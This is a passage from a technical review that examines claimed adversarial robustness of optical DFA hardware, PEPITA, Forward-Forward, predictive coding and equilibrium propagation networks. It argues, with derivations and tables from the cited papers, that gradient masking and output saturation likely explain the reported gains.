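$$|u^{\top}v|^2 = v^{\top}Qv, \qquad \nabla_v = 2Qv, \qquad Q = \mathrm{Re}(\bar u\,u^{\top}).$$

Multiplying the whole row by a complex number of magnitude 1, or replacing it with its conjugate, leaves $Q$ unchanged. The method of Gupta and colleagues leaves exactly these ambiguities. A recovered matrix could therefore differ greatly from $U$ entry by entry and still give the right gradient, provided the attacker uses it for the whole calculation. The ROPUST attack, as described, substituted the estimate only for the transpose of $U$, where mismatched phases would distort the gradient. An approximate match to the outputs does not guarantee an accurate gradient, so someone would need to run the full attack to find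 out whether such an estimate is good enough.

$U$ can also be measured more directly. According to *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (2021), the device can use interference to output $Uv$ itself, without the squaring that ROPUST relies on to prevent easy recovery. Ohana, Hesslow and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Optical Random Projections Without Holography*, later obtained linear projections from simple combinations of ordinary brightness measurements. Giffon and Gribonval (2022), in *Compressive Clustering with an Optical Processing Unit*, estimated the device's matrix and built a differentiable digital copy, which is what an attacker would need. Clustering with this copy worked about as well as a conventional method on 10-dimensional data but worse on 100-dimensional data, probably because of noise in the device.

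Nobody outside the original group appears to have published an attack on the optical defence. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the device by an overlapping group, is about DFA training rather than defence.

The closest independent evidence comes from electronic analog chips, whose actual weights differ slightly from the intended ones. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes earlier work in which such hardware gave substantial protection, but much less once the attacker could use the hardware to build the attack. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested an IBM chip running a CIFAR-10 network. They estimated the chip's weights from its inputs and outputs, and attacks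 built from these estimates were stronger than attacks built on a software model of the chip.

The IBM chip still resisted attacks better than a digital accelerator, but its weights and outputs also fluctuate from run to run. This noise can mask gradients even when the usual signs of masking are absent. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), a defence based on random noise showed none of the five signs but was still vulnerable to an attack that averaged its gradients.

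## PEPITA and other rules that use only forward passes

PEPITA has no backward pass, unlike feedback alignment, which keeps backpropagation's backward pass but uses random weights in it. PEPITA runs the network forward twice on each training image, mixes the error from the first run into the image for the second, and computes the weight updates from the difference in activity between the two runs. Its robustness results deserve more attention than most of those for feedback alignment because the attacker used the forward weights. The results still look like gradient masking, most likely caused by saturation.

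### How PEPITA learns

Dellaferrera and Kreiman (2022), in *Error-driven Input Modulation*, introduced the rule, whose name stands for "Present the Error to Perturb the Input To modulate Activity". For an image $x$, let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network forward on $x$ to get the activities $h_1,\dots,h_L$, and compute the error $e = h_L - y$.
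2. Multiply $e$ by a fixed random matrix $F$, which turns one number per class into one number per pixel, and subtract the result from the image to get $x - Fe$.
3. Run the network forward again on this altered image to get new activities $h_1^{\mathrm{err}},\dots,h_L^{\mathrm{err}}$.
4. Update the weights, with $h_0^{\mathrm{err}} = x - Fe$:

$$\Delta W_l = -\eta\,(h_l - h_l^{\mathrm{err}})(h_{l-1}^{\mathrm{err}})^{\top}\ \text{ for } l<L, \qquad \Delta W_L = -\eta\,e\,(h_{L-1}^{\mathrm{err}})^{\top}.$$

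*Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback* (Srinivasan, Mignacco and colleagues, 2023) gives this form. Other papers add $Fe$ instead of subtracting it, which makes no difference because the entries of $F$ are as likely to be negative as positive.

If the first answer is exactly right, $e$ is zero, the two passes are identical and no weight changes. Otherwise, because $F$ is small, the first hidden layer's activity changes by approximately

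$$h_1 - h_1^{\mathrm{err}} \approx (W_1 F e)\odot\phi'(a_1).$$

In a network with one hidden layer, PEPITA uses $W_1Fe$ where backpropagation would use $W_2^{\top}\delta_2$. PEPITA therefore behaves much like feedback alignment with $W_1F$ as the feedback matrix. The argument for why random feedback works also applies, because the updates push $W_2$ toward the transpose of $W_1F$. The feedback matrix changes as training updates $W_1$, but PEPITA avoids weight transport because no step uses transposed forward weights.

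In the two-input network from the earlier worked example, the input is $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the hidden activity is $(0.7, 0.3)$. Suppose the error is 1 and $F$ is $(0.1, 0.05)$. The altered input is then $(0.4, 0.15)$, the new hidden activity is $(0.55, 0.25)$, and the difference in hidden activity, which is the learning signal, is $(0.15, 0.05)$. Backpropagation's signal would be $(2, 1)$, which is much larger but only 8° away. This close match is due to chance, because $F$ is random. With $F = (-0.1, 0.05)$ the angle would be 135°, and the hidden layer would learn in the wrong direction until the output weights had adapted.

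Dellaferrera and Kreiman compare the altered input to the effect of neuromodulators, chemicals that can change activity in the brain's visual areas. The error is the only signal that the whole network shares, and it arrives with the input.

PEPITA works best in shallow networks. *Forward Target Propagation* (2025), which proposes a rival forward-only rule, notes that PEPITA struggled beyond three hidden layers, and that normalising the activity helped deeper networks converge but did not stop the loss of accuracy. With two convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, PEPITA reached 27.6% accuracy, the rival rule 30.0% and backpropagation 37.8%.

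### Two learning rates, two opposite results

In *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Robustness*, Tristany Farinha, Ortner and colleagues (2023) tested PEPITA on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every network had one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units and a softmax output, and the stated training loss was squared error. They criticise Akrout's earlier attack on feedback alignment as much too weak because it used the random feedback matrices. Their own attack computed the gradient through the forward weights.

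The main attack was PGD with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.1, run with the attack library AdverTorch. The library's default settings have the same ε and number of steps, but a step size of 0.01.

They tried 50 learning rates for each rule and chose among the resulting networks once by clean accuracy and once by accuracy under attack. No network in this table was adversarially trained. Each accuracy is an average over five random seeds.

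| Dataset | Rule | Rate chosen for clean accuracy | Clean | PGD | Rate chosen for robust accuracy | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BP | 0.123 | 98.58% | 2.50% | 0.378 | 94.22% | 92.72% |
| MNIST | PEPITA | 0.255 | 98.16% | 0.06% | 0.378 | 97.69% | 97.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | BP | 0.051 | 90.52% | 1.96% | 0.273 | 44% | 23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PEPITA | 0.016 | 86.46% | 0% | 0.037 | 80.65% | 80.48% |
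| CIFAR-10 | BP | 0.008 | 57.05% | 0% | 0.039 | 10.00% | 9.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | PEPITA | 0.012 | 52.15% | 0% | 0.025 | 41.82% | 41.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | BP | 0.035 | 27.54% | 0% | 0.180 | 9.08% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | PEPITA | 0.029 | 25.88% | 0% | 0.061 | 17.10% | 16.76% |

With the learning rates most people would choose, PEPITA has no robustness, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it does slightly worse than BP. The claim that PEPITA is intrinsically more robust depends on the other set of learning rates.

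There, the change is enormous. On MNIST, raising PEPITA's learning rate by half, from 0.255 to 0.378, took its accuracy under attack from almost zero to 97.56% and cost only half a point of clean accuracy. (The rate of 0.378 also lies outside the range of 0.001 to 0.3 that the paper says it searched.)

Tripling BP's learning rate on MNIST also raised its accuracy under attack, from 2.5% to 92.72%. When Tristany Farinha and colleagues gave BP adversarial training, it reached only 89.93%. A high learning rate is unlikely to be a better defence than adversarial training, so the attack probably stopped working.

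The CIFAR-10 result is even harder to accept. PEPITA lost only 0.09 points, a net change of nine images in a test set of 10,000, although the network had one hidden layer and no defence. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can turn any image whose pixel values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8 into uniform grey, and can remove much of the contrast from the rest. The best network on RobustBench loses 18 points, falling to about 75% accuracy, under perturbations a tenth as large.

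There is slightly more room for doubt on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A network that thresholded pixels at 0.5 would undo most changes of 0.3. A network trained with PEPITA could in principle have learned to do something similar, although PEPITA's updates don't specifically encourage it. This would not work on CIFAR-10, because its pixels take the full range of values.

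BP's results on CIFAR-10 at the higher learning rate do not show that it is less robust than PEPITA. Tristany Farinha and colleagues report that some BP networks failed to learn at such rates. A network that gives every image the same label is 10% accurate on CIFAR-10, and no attack can lower that accuracy.

### Adversarial training with PEPITA

They then added adversarial images to the training data and again chose learning rates by clean accuracy. One set of networks was trained with PGD images and another with FGSM images, which are faster to compute. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

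| Dataset | BP, PGD images | PEPITA, PGD images | BP, FGSM images | PEPITA, FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73% / 89.93% | 98.18% / 97.30% | 98.93% / 86.25% | 98.00% / 97.81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.16% / 67.42% | 83.73% / 83.19% | 84.90% / 57.95% | 80.70% / 80.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.83% / 8.58% | 45.12% / 44.94% | 51.56% / 0.05% | 41.22% / 41.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.45% / 2.11% | 22.30% / 2.9% | 26.59% / 1.19% | 17.89% / 17.53% |

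To compare the rules at similar clean accuracy, Tristany Farinha and colleagues selected the most robust networks they could find at 13 levels of clean accuracy on MNIST. PGD lowered accuracy by an average of 0.26 points for PEPITA and 8.05 points for BP. Doubling BP's training time did not eliminate the difference.

This comparison controls for clean accuracy, unlike many studies of these rules, but it still relies on a single attack. Picking the network with the highest PGD accuracy favours networks with masked gradients as much as robust ones.

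PEPITA's CIFAR-100 results are odd. Its accuracy under PGD was 16.76% with no adversarial training, 17.53% after training on FGSM images, and only 2.9% after training on PGD images, even though PGD is the stronger attack. The learning rates were 0.061, 0.041 and 0.021 respectively, which may explain part of the difference but cannot explain all of it. On CIFAR-10, PEPITA used a rate of 0.012 both with and without PGD training, and PGD training raised its accuracy under attack from zero to 44.94%.

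That rise could reflect real robustness, but masking the gradient can also lower the adversarial training loss. If the gradient vanishes, PGD can no longer find difficult images, even though the network has not learned to resist them. Tristany Farinha and colleagues describe a related failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on FGSM images resists FGSM but has almost no accuracy under PGD. They write that neither rule suffered from it, but BP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.06% under FGSM and 0.05% under PGD.

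### Does a separate feedback pathway protect the network?

Tristany Farinha and colleagues hypothesize that PEPITA's advantage comes from its feedback pathway. BP updates the first layer by $-\eta\,\delta_1x^{\top}$, and FGSM changes the image by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(W_1^{\top}\delta_1)$. Both use $\delta_1$, the error signal sent back through the transposed forward weights. The researchers argue that attacks should therefore do more damage to networks trained with this signal, and that networks trained another way may be safer. They call for a theoretical explanation.

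Weight updates and attacks both use $\delta_1$, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the $\delta_1$ in an update comes from a network still in training and the $\delta_1$ in an attack comes from the finished one. The hypothesis holds only if BP's updates leave the weights in a state that makes $\delta_1$ more useful to an attacker.

One can calculate what a single update does. Suppose $\delta_1$ for an image stays the same while the first layer's weights change. Writing $u$ for PEPITA's activity difference $h_1 - h_1^{\mathrm{err}}$ and ignoring the small term $Fe$, the input gradient changes by

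$$\text{BP: } -\eta\,\lVert\delta_1\rVert^2\,x, \qquad \text{PEPITA: } -\eta\,(u\cdot\delta_1)\,x.$$

Both rules add a multiple of the training image to the gradient. When PEPITA is learning well, $u$ lies within 90° of $\delta_1$, so the multiple has the same sign under both rules. The two rules could still produce different networks after thousands of updates, but this calculation gives no reason to expect PEPITA's to be more robust.

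The experiments also fit the hypothesis poorly. On MNIST, PEPITA used the same separate pathway at both learning rates, but its accuracy under attack was 0.06% at one and 97.56% at the other, so the pathway alone was not enough to produce robustness. It was not necessary either, since BP reached 92.72% using the transposed weights.

Feedback alignment and DFA also learn through separate pathways. If the hypothesis held for these rules, they should have kept a clear advantage under attacks through the forward weights. Lin and Sengupta ran such an attack and called the apparent resilience largely an artefact.

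An earlier version of the PEPITA paper, *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Training* (2023), describes an experiment meant to support the hypothesis. Tristany Farinha and colleagues added random noise to BP's error signal during training to see whether imprecise updates alone would make a network robust. No amount of noise helped, and too much stopped the network from learning. They concluded that PEPITA's feedback contains information essential to robustness. The result is evidence against the idea that any noisy gradient makes a network robust. It doesn't distinguish between a protective pathway and saturated outputs as explanations for PEPITA's robustness, because noise could easily fail to produce either. The later version omits the experiment and proposes a more specific one for future work, which would add noise chosen to make BP's gradients resemble PEPITA's.

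### Why saturation is the likelier explanation

A saturated network is so confident that its input gradient rounds to zero. Its clean and attacked accuracy would be almost equal at any ε, whether it was trained with BP or PEPITA.

Higher learning rates make it more likely. If the output layer takes one PEPITA step on a single image, the logits for that image change by approximately

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\lVert h_1\rVert^2\,e.$$

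With the initial weights used here and MNIST pixels between 0 and 1, $\lVert h_1\rVert^2$ is about 115. At a learning rate of 0.378, one update on a badly misclassified image could therefore widen the gap between the correct logit and the others by about 43. Averaging over a batch of 64 images makes the actual step smaller, but momentum and growing hidden activity make later steps larger, so large gaps are at least plausible.

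How large they must be depends on the loss that the attacker maximises, which Tristany Farinha and colleagues do not state. AdverTorch lets the user choose the loss, though its own PGD example uses cross-entropy. If the attack used squared error, as the training did, its gradient would round to zero at a gap of about 44 to 52, roughly half the gap required with cross-entropy.

PEPITA's results under PGD are also nearly all-or-nothing. In 15 of the 16 results in the two tables, accuracy is either below 0.1% or within 0.9 points of clean accuracy. The exception is CIFAR-100 after PGD training. Adversarially trained BP networks mostly fall in between, which is normal for a network that resists some attacks and not others. An attack that either works or receives no gradient would produce PEPITA's pattern.

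After training on FGSM images, PEPITA's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.22% on clean images, 41.22% under FGSM and 41.00% under PGD. This is another small clue that the gradient used by the attacks may have been zero. With a zero gradient, FGSM would return the original image, while AdverTorch's PGD would still add some noise because it starts from a random point by default. The figures fit this closely, but the spread across seeds changed slightly under FGSM, so the attack must have altered at least some predictions.

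Saturation could explain why PEPITA trained successfully at learning rates where BP failed. With a softmax output and squared error, BP's error signal includes the derivative of the softmax. This derivative saturates near zero when the network is very confident, whether it is right or wrong, so a BP network that is confidently wrong barely learns. PEPITA sends back the error $e$ itself, which stays close to 1 for the wrong class. Tristany Farinha and colleagues treat the two output updates as approximately equal because the derivative is bounded, but a bounded derivative can still be close to zero.

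PEPITA may therefore keep learning with very large logits, while BP stops learning. If so, the advantage comes from the output layer, where neither rule uses a feedback pathway. One could test this by training BP with cross-entropy, whose error signal at the logits is also $e$. If BP then shows the same apparent robustness at high learning rates, the feedback pathway is not the cause.

All of this is an inference from the published accuracies. The paper tests only FGSM and PGD, which Tristany Farinha and colleagues list as a limitation, and includes no gradient-free attack, transfer attack or AutoAttack run. It also does not report the logits, which would show directly whether the networks had saturated.

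The code is public and the networks are small, so the checks would take little compute. A good start would be to count the images with a zero gradient and then run PGD on the difference between the logits. The network that PEPITA trained on MNIST at a rate of 0.255 is also an unusually good substitute for a transfer attack on the one trained at 0.378, because the two share an architecture, data and learning rule, and PGD works almost perfectly on the first. If adversarial images from the first network fool the second, the 97.56% is wrong.

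Srinivasan and colleagues later combined PEPITA with weight mirroring to learn $F$, which improved clean accuracy. Tristany Farinha and colleagues suggest testing whether this also improves robustness. A higher score under PGD would not be enough evidence of improved robustness unless the study also measured the logits or used another kind of attack.

### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Hinton (2022), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, proposed a rule that also uses two forward passes but sends no output error to the hidden layers. Each layer has its own objective. It should respond strongly to "positive" data, which is real, and weakly to "negative" data, which is wrong in some way. The strength of the response is called goodness and is usually the sum of the squared activities. As *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) writes it, a layer estimates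 the probability that its input is positive as

$$p(\text{positive}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_j h_{l,j}^2 - \theta\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ is a threshold. Each layer adjusts its weights to make this probability high for positive data and low for negative data. No derivatives pass between layers, which saves memory because the network doesn't need to store its activity for a backward pass. The same paper puts the basic algorithm's accuracy at around 92% on MNIST and 81% on Fashion-MNIST.

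Training a classifier this way requires including the label in the input. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the usual method for MNIST, which replaces the first ten pixels of the image with a code for the label. A digit with its correct label is a positive example, and the same digit with a wrong label is a negative one. At test time, the network runs on the image with each possible label and outputs the label that gives the highest goodness (*LightTune*, 2026).

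This looks unlike an ordinary classifier, but an attacker can treat it as one. Let $G(x,k)$ be the total goodness over all layers when image $x$ carries label $k$. These totals play the part of logits, and the attacker wants to lower the margin

$$m(x) = G(x,y) - \max_{k\neq y} G(x,k).$$

The network misclassifies the image once $m$ is negative. Every step from the pixels to $m$ is differentiable almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives the true input gradient even though training never used it.

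An attack can easily compute only part of that gradient. Forward-Forward software often blocks derivatives between layers, because training does not need them. If an attack reuses this code, only the first layer's goodness contributes to the gradient at the image. The wrong loss can also weaken the attack. Lowering the goodness of the correct label does not change the prediction if the goodness of every other label falls just as far. And because goodness sums squares over hundreds of units, the totals for different labels can differ by large amounts, so cross-entropy on them may saturate where the margin would not.

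A student project by the GitHub user shashvatshah9 (2023), *Adversarial Attack on Feed Forward Networks*, compared Forward-Forward with a ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to its summary, Forward-Forward was less accurate than the ResNet at small ε but more accurate at large ε. The author takes this as a sign that the algorithm could resist increasingly severe attacks, and reports that adversarial training improved it further.

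The summary omits which attack was used and how it computed the gradient. A network that does worse at small ε but holds its accuracy as ε grows shows a warning sign of gradient masking. The two networks also differ in architecture, so even a sound attack would not show that the learning rule caused the difference. The usual definition of robustness concerns small perturbations, and Forward-Forward did worse on those.

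## Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation both let a network's activity settle before changing its weights. One version of predictive coding computes exactly the same weight updates as backpropagation, so networks trained with either of these two methods should be equally robust.

Papers on these rules often conflate two claims. One is that training with the rule produces more robust weights. The other is that a network's predictions are more robust if its activity settles while it classifies an image, whichever rule trained it. When settling is part of the prediction, a white-box attacker has to differentiate through it to get the true input gradient, and the attacks in several of the experiments below did not do this.

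### How predictive coding trains a network

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain, in which each cortical area predicts the activity of the area below and receives back only the part it failed to predict. In the version for training classifiers, the predictions usually run from the image toward the class. Layer $l$ has an activity $v_l$ that may differ from the previous layer's prediction of it. The prediction error and the energy of the whole network are

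$$e_l = v_l - \phi(W_l v_{l-1}), \qquad F = \tfrac12\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert e_l\rVert^2.$$

During training, the image fixes $v_0$ and the correct label fixes $v_L$. The hidden layers start at their forward-pass values and then move downhill on $F$. Once they have settled, the weights move downhill on $F$ too. With $a_l = W_l v_{l-1}$ and a settling step size $\gamma$, the two updates are

$$\Delta v_l = \gamma\left(-e_l + W_{l+1}^{\top}\left(e_{l+1}\odot\phi'(a_{l+1})\right)\right), \qquad \Delta W_l = \eta\left(e_l\odot\phi'(a_l)\right)v_{l-1}^{\top}.$$

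In the first update, the $-e_l$ term moves a layer's activity toward its predicted value, while the other term moves it toward values that better predict the next layer. Each weight change is a product of the error on one side of the connection and the activity on the other, so it needs only local information.

The settling step still contains $W_{l+1}^{\top}$, so the basic rule does not solve the weight transport problem. *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (Ganjidoost and Orchard, 2024) uses separate feedback weights and gives them the same updates as the forward weights. Any initial difference between the two sets then matters less as the weights grow.

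### When the updates match backpropagation

When the hidden activity stops changing, the settling equation gives

$$e_l = W_{l+1}^{\top}\left(e_{l+1}\odot\phi'(a_{l+1})\right).$$

Multiplying both sides by $\phi'(a_l)$ gives backpropagation's equation for $\delta_l$, with $e_l\odot\phi'(a_l)$ in place of $\delta_l$ and the opposite sign. But the activities change during settling, so the errors and derivatives differ from those of the forward pass.

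A linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows the effect. Let the input be 1, the weights $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$, and the target 1. The forward pass gives a hidden activity $v$ of 1 and an output of 2. With the input fixed at 1 and the output fixed at the target, the energy is $\tfrac12(v-1)^2+\tfrac12(1-2v)^2$, which is lowest at $v=0.6$.

| | Backpropagation | Strict predictive coding | With fixed predictions |
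|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity in the weight update | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Error at the output | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Error at the hidden unit | −2 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Change in $w_1$ (per unit of $\eta$) | −2 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Change in $w_2$ (per unit of $\eta$) | −1 | −0.12 | −1 |

Strict predictive coding makes much smaller changes, in a direction about 10° from backpropagation's. For any linear network with one hidden layer, the settled output error is

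$$e_2 = (I + W_2W_2^{\top})^{-1}(y - W_2W_1x),$$

whereas backpropagation uses $y - W_2W_1x$ itself. Settling therefore shrinks the error most in the output directions over which the hidden layer has most influence.

Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, measured the mismatch in a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST. Even after more than 100 small settling steps, the strict rule's updates resembled backpropagation's only in the last two layers and differed substantially in the first two. The two rules still reached similar accuracy. On a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, the strict rule failed, with the loss continuing to grow.

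The last column of the table uses a modification called the fixed prediction assumption. The network stores the predictions from the forward pass and uses them throughout settling, instead of recomputing them as the activities change. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, proved that the settled errors then equal backpropagation's gradients, for any differentiable program as well as for layered networks. Rosenbaum showed that with a step size of 1, the errors match these gradients exactly after only as many steps as the network has layers. Each error then changes once, in the same order as in backpropagation.

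Millidge and colleagues checked their proof numerically by using predictive coding to compute the derivative of a loss with respect to the input of a small, highly nonlinear function. The result converged to the value from automatic differentiation. An attacker who used predictive coding's error signal would therefore get nearly the true input gradient, unlike an attacker who sent the error through feedback alignment's random matrices.

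### What the equivalence implies for robustness

If the updates match, the argument against a robustness advantage is short:

1. Two networks that start with the same weights and receive the same updates end with the same weights.
2. At test time no label holds the output in place, and settling then gives the same result as one forward pass.
3. The two networks therefore compute the same function and have the same adversarial examples.

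The second step follows from the settling equation. With the output free, the activity can settle only where $e_L=0$. This makes $e_{L-1}$ zero, and so on back to the first layer, so every layer's activity equals its prediction. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) relies on this result to switch a network between the two training methods.

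The first step holds only approximately on real hardware, because small rounding differences accumulate during training. Rosenbaum saw differences of similar size between two runs of the same training program with the same random seed. Under these conditions, predictive coding should change robustness about as much as repeating a backpropagation run does.

Real networks may not meet the conditions for equivalence. Many use strict predictive coding, and others stop settling early. Rosenbaum's updates, computed with fixed predictions but 20 steps of size 0.1, pointed in a similar direction to backpropagation's but didn't match them. Studies may also choose different learning rates for the two rules. Any of these differences can lead to different weights, in which case the equivalence argument doesn't predict which network will be more robust.

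### Do the 2024 stability theorems cover adversarial examples?

Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, analyse the strict rule and claim robustness to perturbations of the input, the weights and the initial activity. Their theorems cover only the last two. According to a note in the paper, $x$ in the theorems stands for the network's internal activity, not its input features.

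The theorem they name for robustness disturbs the trained weights $W^*$ by a small $\Delta W$ and lets training continue. At time $t$ the weights then satisfy

$$\lVert W(t)-W^*\rVert \le Ce^{-\lambda t}\lVert\Delta W\rVert + O(\epsilon),$$

where $C$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants and $\epsilon$ is the size of the disturbance. The leftover term is as large as the disturbance itself, so the inequality as written does not guarantee a full return to $W^*$. Even a full return would set predictive coding apart less than the paper suggests, because plain gradient descent also returns to a minimum after a small push if the loss curves upward in every direction there.

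An attacker changes the image after training, when the weights are fixed. To cover that case, a theorem would have to bound how much the class scores can change when each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and compare that bound with the gap between the scores. Stable training is not enough. In the two-input network from the earlier worked example, a change of 0.075 to each input would still flip the class even if training could restore the weights after every disturbance.

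The theorems also assume smooth nonlinearities, which excludes ReLU. The paper's main experiments compare accuracy and training speed and include no attacks, but some of the trained networks would be good ones to attack. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached 88.02% accuracy with strict predictive coding and 88.16% with backpropagation. Both versions classify with an ordinary forward pass, so AutoAttack would work on them unchanged, but nobody appears to have published that test.

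### Attacks on graph networks

*Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding* (Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz, 2022) comes closest to testing the weights that predictive coding produces. It trains graph neural networks, which classify connected items such as scientific papers, using each paper's features and those of the papers it is linked to by citation. An attacker adds or removes citations or alters features, and the size of the attack is the number of changes rather than $\varepsilon$. The predictive coding and backpropagation networks had the same structure and nearly the same clean accuracy.

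The main attack, Nettack, made up to five changes around each of 1,000 target papers. The robustness score is the sum of the accuracies after one to five changes, each multiplied by the number of changes, so a perfect network scores 15. Predictive coding scored 3.26 on the CORA dataset, 2.73 on CiteSeer and 4.21 on PubMed, while backpropagation scored 2.05, 1.98 and 1.14. The backpropagation scores came from another group's paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

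Nettack chooses its changes using a separate surrogate model, which makes this a transfer attack, so the advantage may only mean that the predictive coding network differs more from the surrogate. The paper's appendix adds a gradient-based attack called FGA, without stating which network supplied the gradient:

| Changes | CORA, backpropagation | CORA, predictive coding | CiteSeer, backpropagation | CiteSeer, predictive coding |
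|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 78.3% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 42.4% | 42.3% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 27.3% | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On CORA the advantage vanishes at three changes. On CiteSeer it stays at a few points, but accuracy varied by 3 to 9 points between runs, so these differences are weak evidence. (Byiringiro and colleagues also found gains when an attacker corrupted the training graph. That tests how well a network learns from bad data, which is a different problem from adversarial examples.)

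### Settling while the network classifies

In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) show how settling can affect a classifier's predictions without changing its weights. They froze the weights of two ImageNet networks already trained with backpropagation, then added feedback connections trained to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. To classify an image, the network runs forward once, then settles by repeatedly updating each layer's activity, combining the forward signal with the feedback and a correction that reduces the reconstruction error.

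Before the first update, the network gives the same answers as the original classifier, so any later gain must come from settling. Choksi and colleagues report gains against random noise and adversarial attacks. However, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues warn in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) that the adversarial tests covered very few settling steps and could be misleading.

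The usual explanation for such gains is that settling networks have attractors, stable states that they return to after a small disturbance to their activity. But an adversarial image changes the input and stays in place during settling, so it moves the attractor itself. For example, a single unit that repeatedly updates its activity by $s \leftarrow 0.9s + x$ settles at $s=10x$ wherever it starts, but it magnifies any change in the input tenfold.

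More generally, if a network settles to a state satisfying $s^*=g(s^*,x)$, its sensitivity to the image is

$$\frac{ds^*}{dx} = \left(I-\frac{\partial g}{\partial s}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}.$$

The inverse can shrink or enlarge a perturbation, even when settling is stable. An attacker can use the same formula to compute the exact gradient through the settling process. Backpropagating through enough settling steps gives nearly the same gradient.

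Ganjidoost and Orchard instead used settling to clean up an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Their predictive coding network predicts from the class toward the image. It first settles with the adversarial image held fixed. It then settles again with the pixels free to change, and the classifier receives the altered image.

They tested FGSM, PGD, its variant BIM, and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong class. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled their convolutional classifier, counting only images that the predictive coding network had classified correctly before the attack.

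| Dataset | Attack | Without clean-up | With clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W | 74.0% | 11.6% |
| MNIST | average of FGSM, PGD and BIM | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 99.96% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | average of FGSM, PGD and BIM | 76.1% | 53.2% |

The predictive coding network classified only 23% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the results in the table come from an unusual minority of images. On MNIST images that the network had misclassified, the clean-up made almost no difference to FGSM, PGD and BIM attacks, which fooled the classifier 37.1% of the time before the clean-up and 37.2% after.

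All the attacks used the gradient of the classifier alone, without running the settling process, so they are transfer attacks on the combined system. This probably explains why the clean-up worked so well against C&W. That attack makes small changes, which tend to leave an image just past the decision boundary, where almost any alteration may bring it back. Gaussian blur also helped, though usually less. Ganjidoost and Orchard describe the defence as ineffective against FGSM, PGD and BIM and leave the reason for future work.

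A proper test would include the clean-up in every step of the attack and either differentiate through it or use BPDA. The perturbation size is also unclear. The paper gives $\varepsilon=0.75$ for FGSM, PGD and BIM, but on the usual scale from 0 to 1, attacks that large should succeed far more often than 22% of the time. The paper elsewhere gives $\varepsilon$ as a percentage, so it may mean 0.75%.

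### How equilibrium propagation works

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, trains networks whose layers are connected in both directions. Each layer receives input from the layers on both sides, through $W_n$ from below and through $W_{n+1}^{\top}$ from above. Leaving out the nonlinearity and pooling, the network's energy function and settling step are

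$$\Phi = \sum_n s_{n+1}^{\top}W_{n+1}s_n, \qquad s_n \leftarrow W_ns_{n-1}+W_{n+1}^{\top}s_{n+1}.$$

The network first settles with only the image held in place, which also gives its prediction. For training, it then settles twice more, with a small force of strength $\beta$ pushing the output toward the correct label and then away from it. The weight update compares the two resulting states:

$$\Delta W_n \propto \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(s_n^{\beta}(s_{n-1}^{\beta})^{\top} - s_n^{-\beta}(s_{n-1}^{-\beta})^{\top}\right).$$

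Each weight update uses only the activity of the two neurons the weight connects. As $\beta$ shrinks, the update approaches the gradient of the loss at the settled state, so backpropagation through the settling process should train the same network to similar weights. The equivalence argument therefore applies here too, provided the backpropagation network also has feedback connections and settles before its output is read. Unlike in a standard predictive coding classifier, feedback from higher layers affects this network's output, so skipping the settling process changes the output.

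### Attacks on networks trained with equilibrium propagation

Mansingh and colleagues ran the most thorough attacks on any of these settling networks. They trained networks with four convolutional layers using equilibrium propagation and attacked them with PGD, AutoAttack, C&W and Square. Their PGD attack differentiated through the settling steps and became stronger as it included more of them, until it leveled off at about 60 or 70. A correct gradient should behave this way, because it converges as the network's activity settles.

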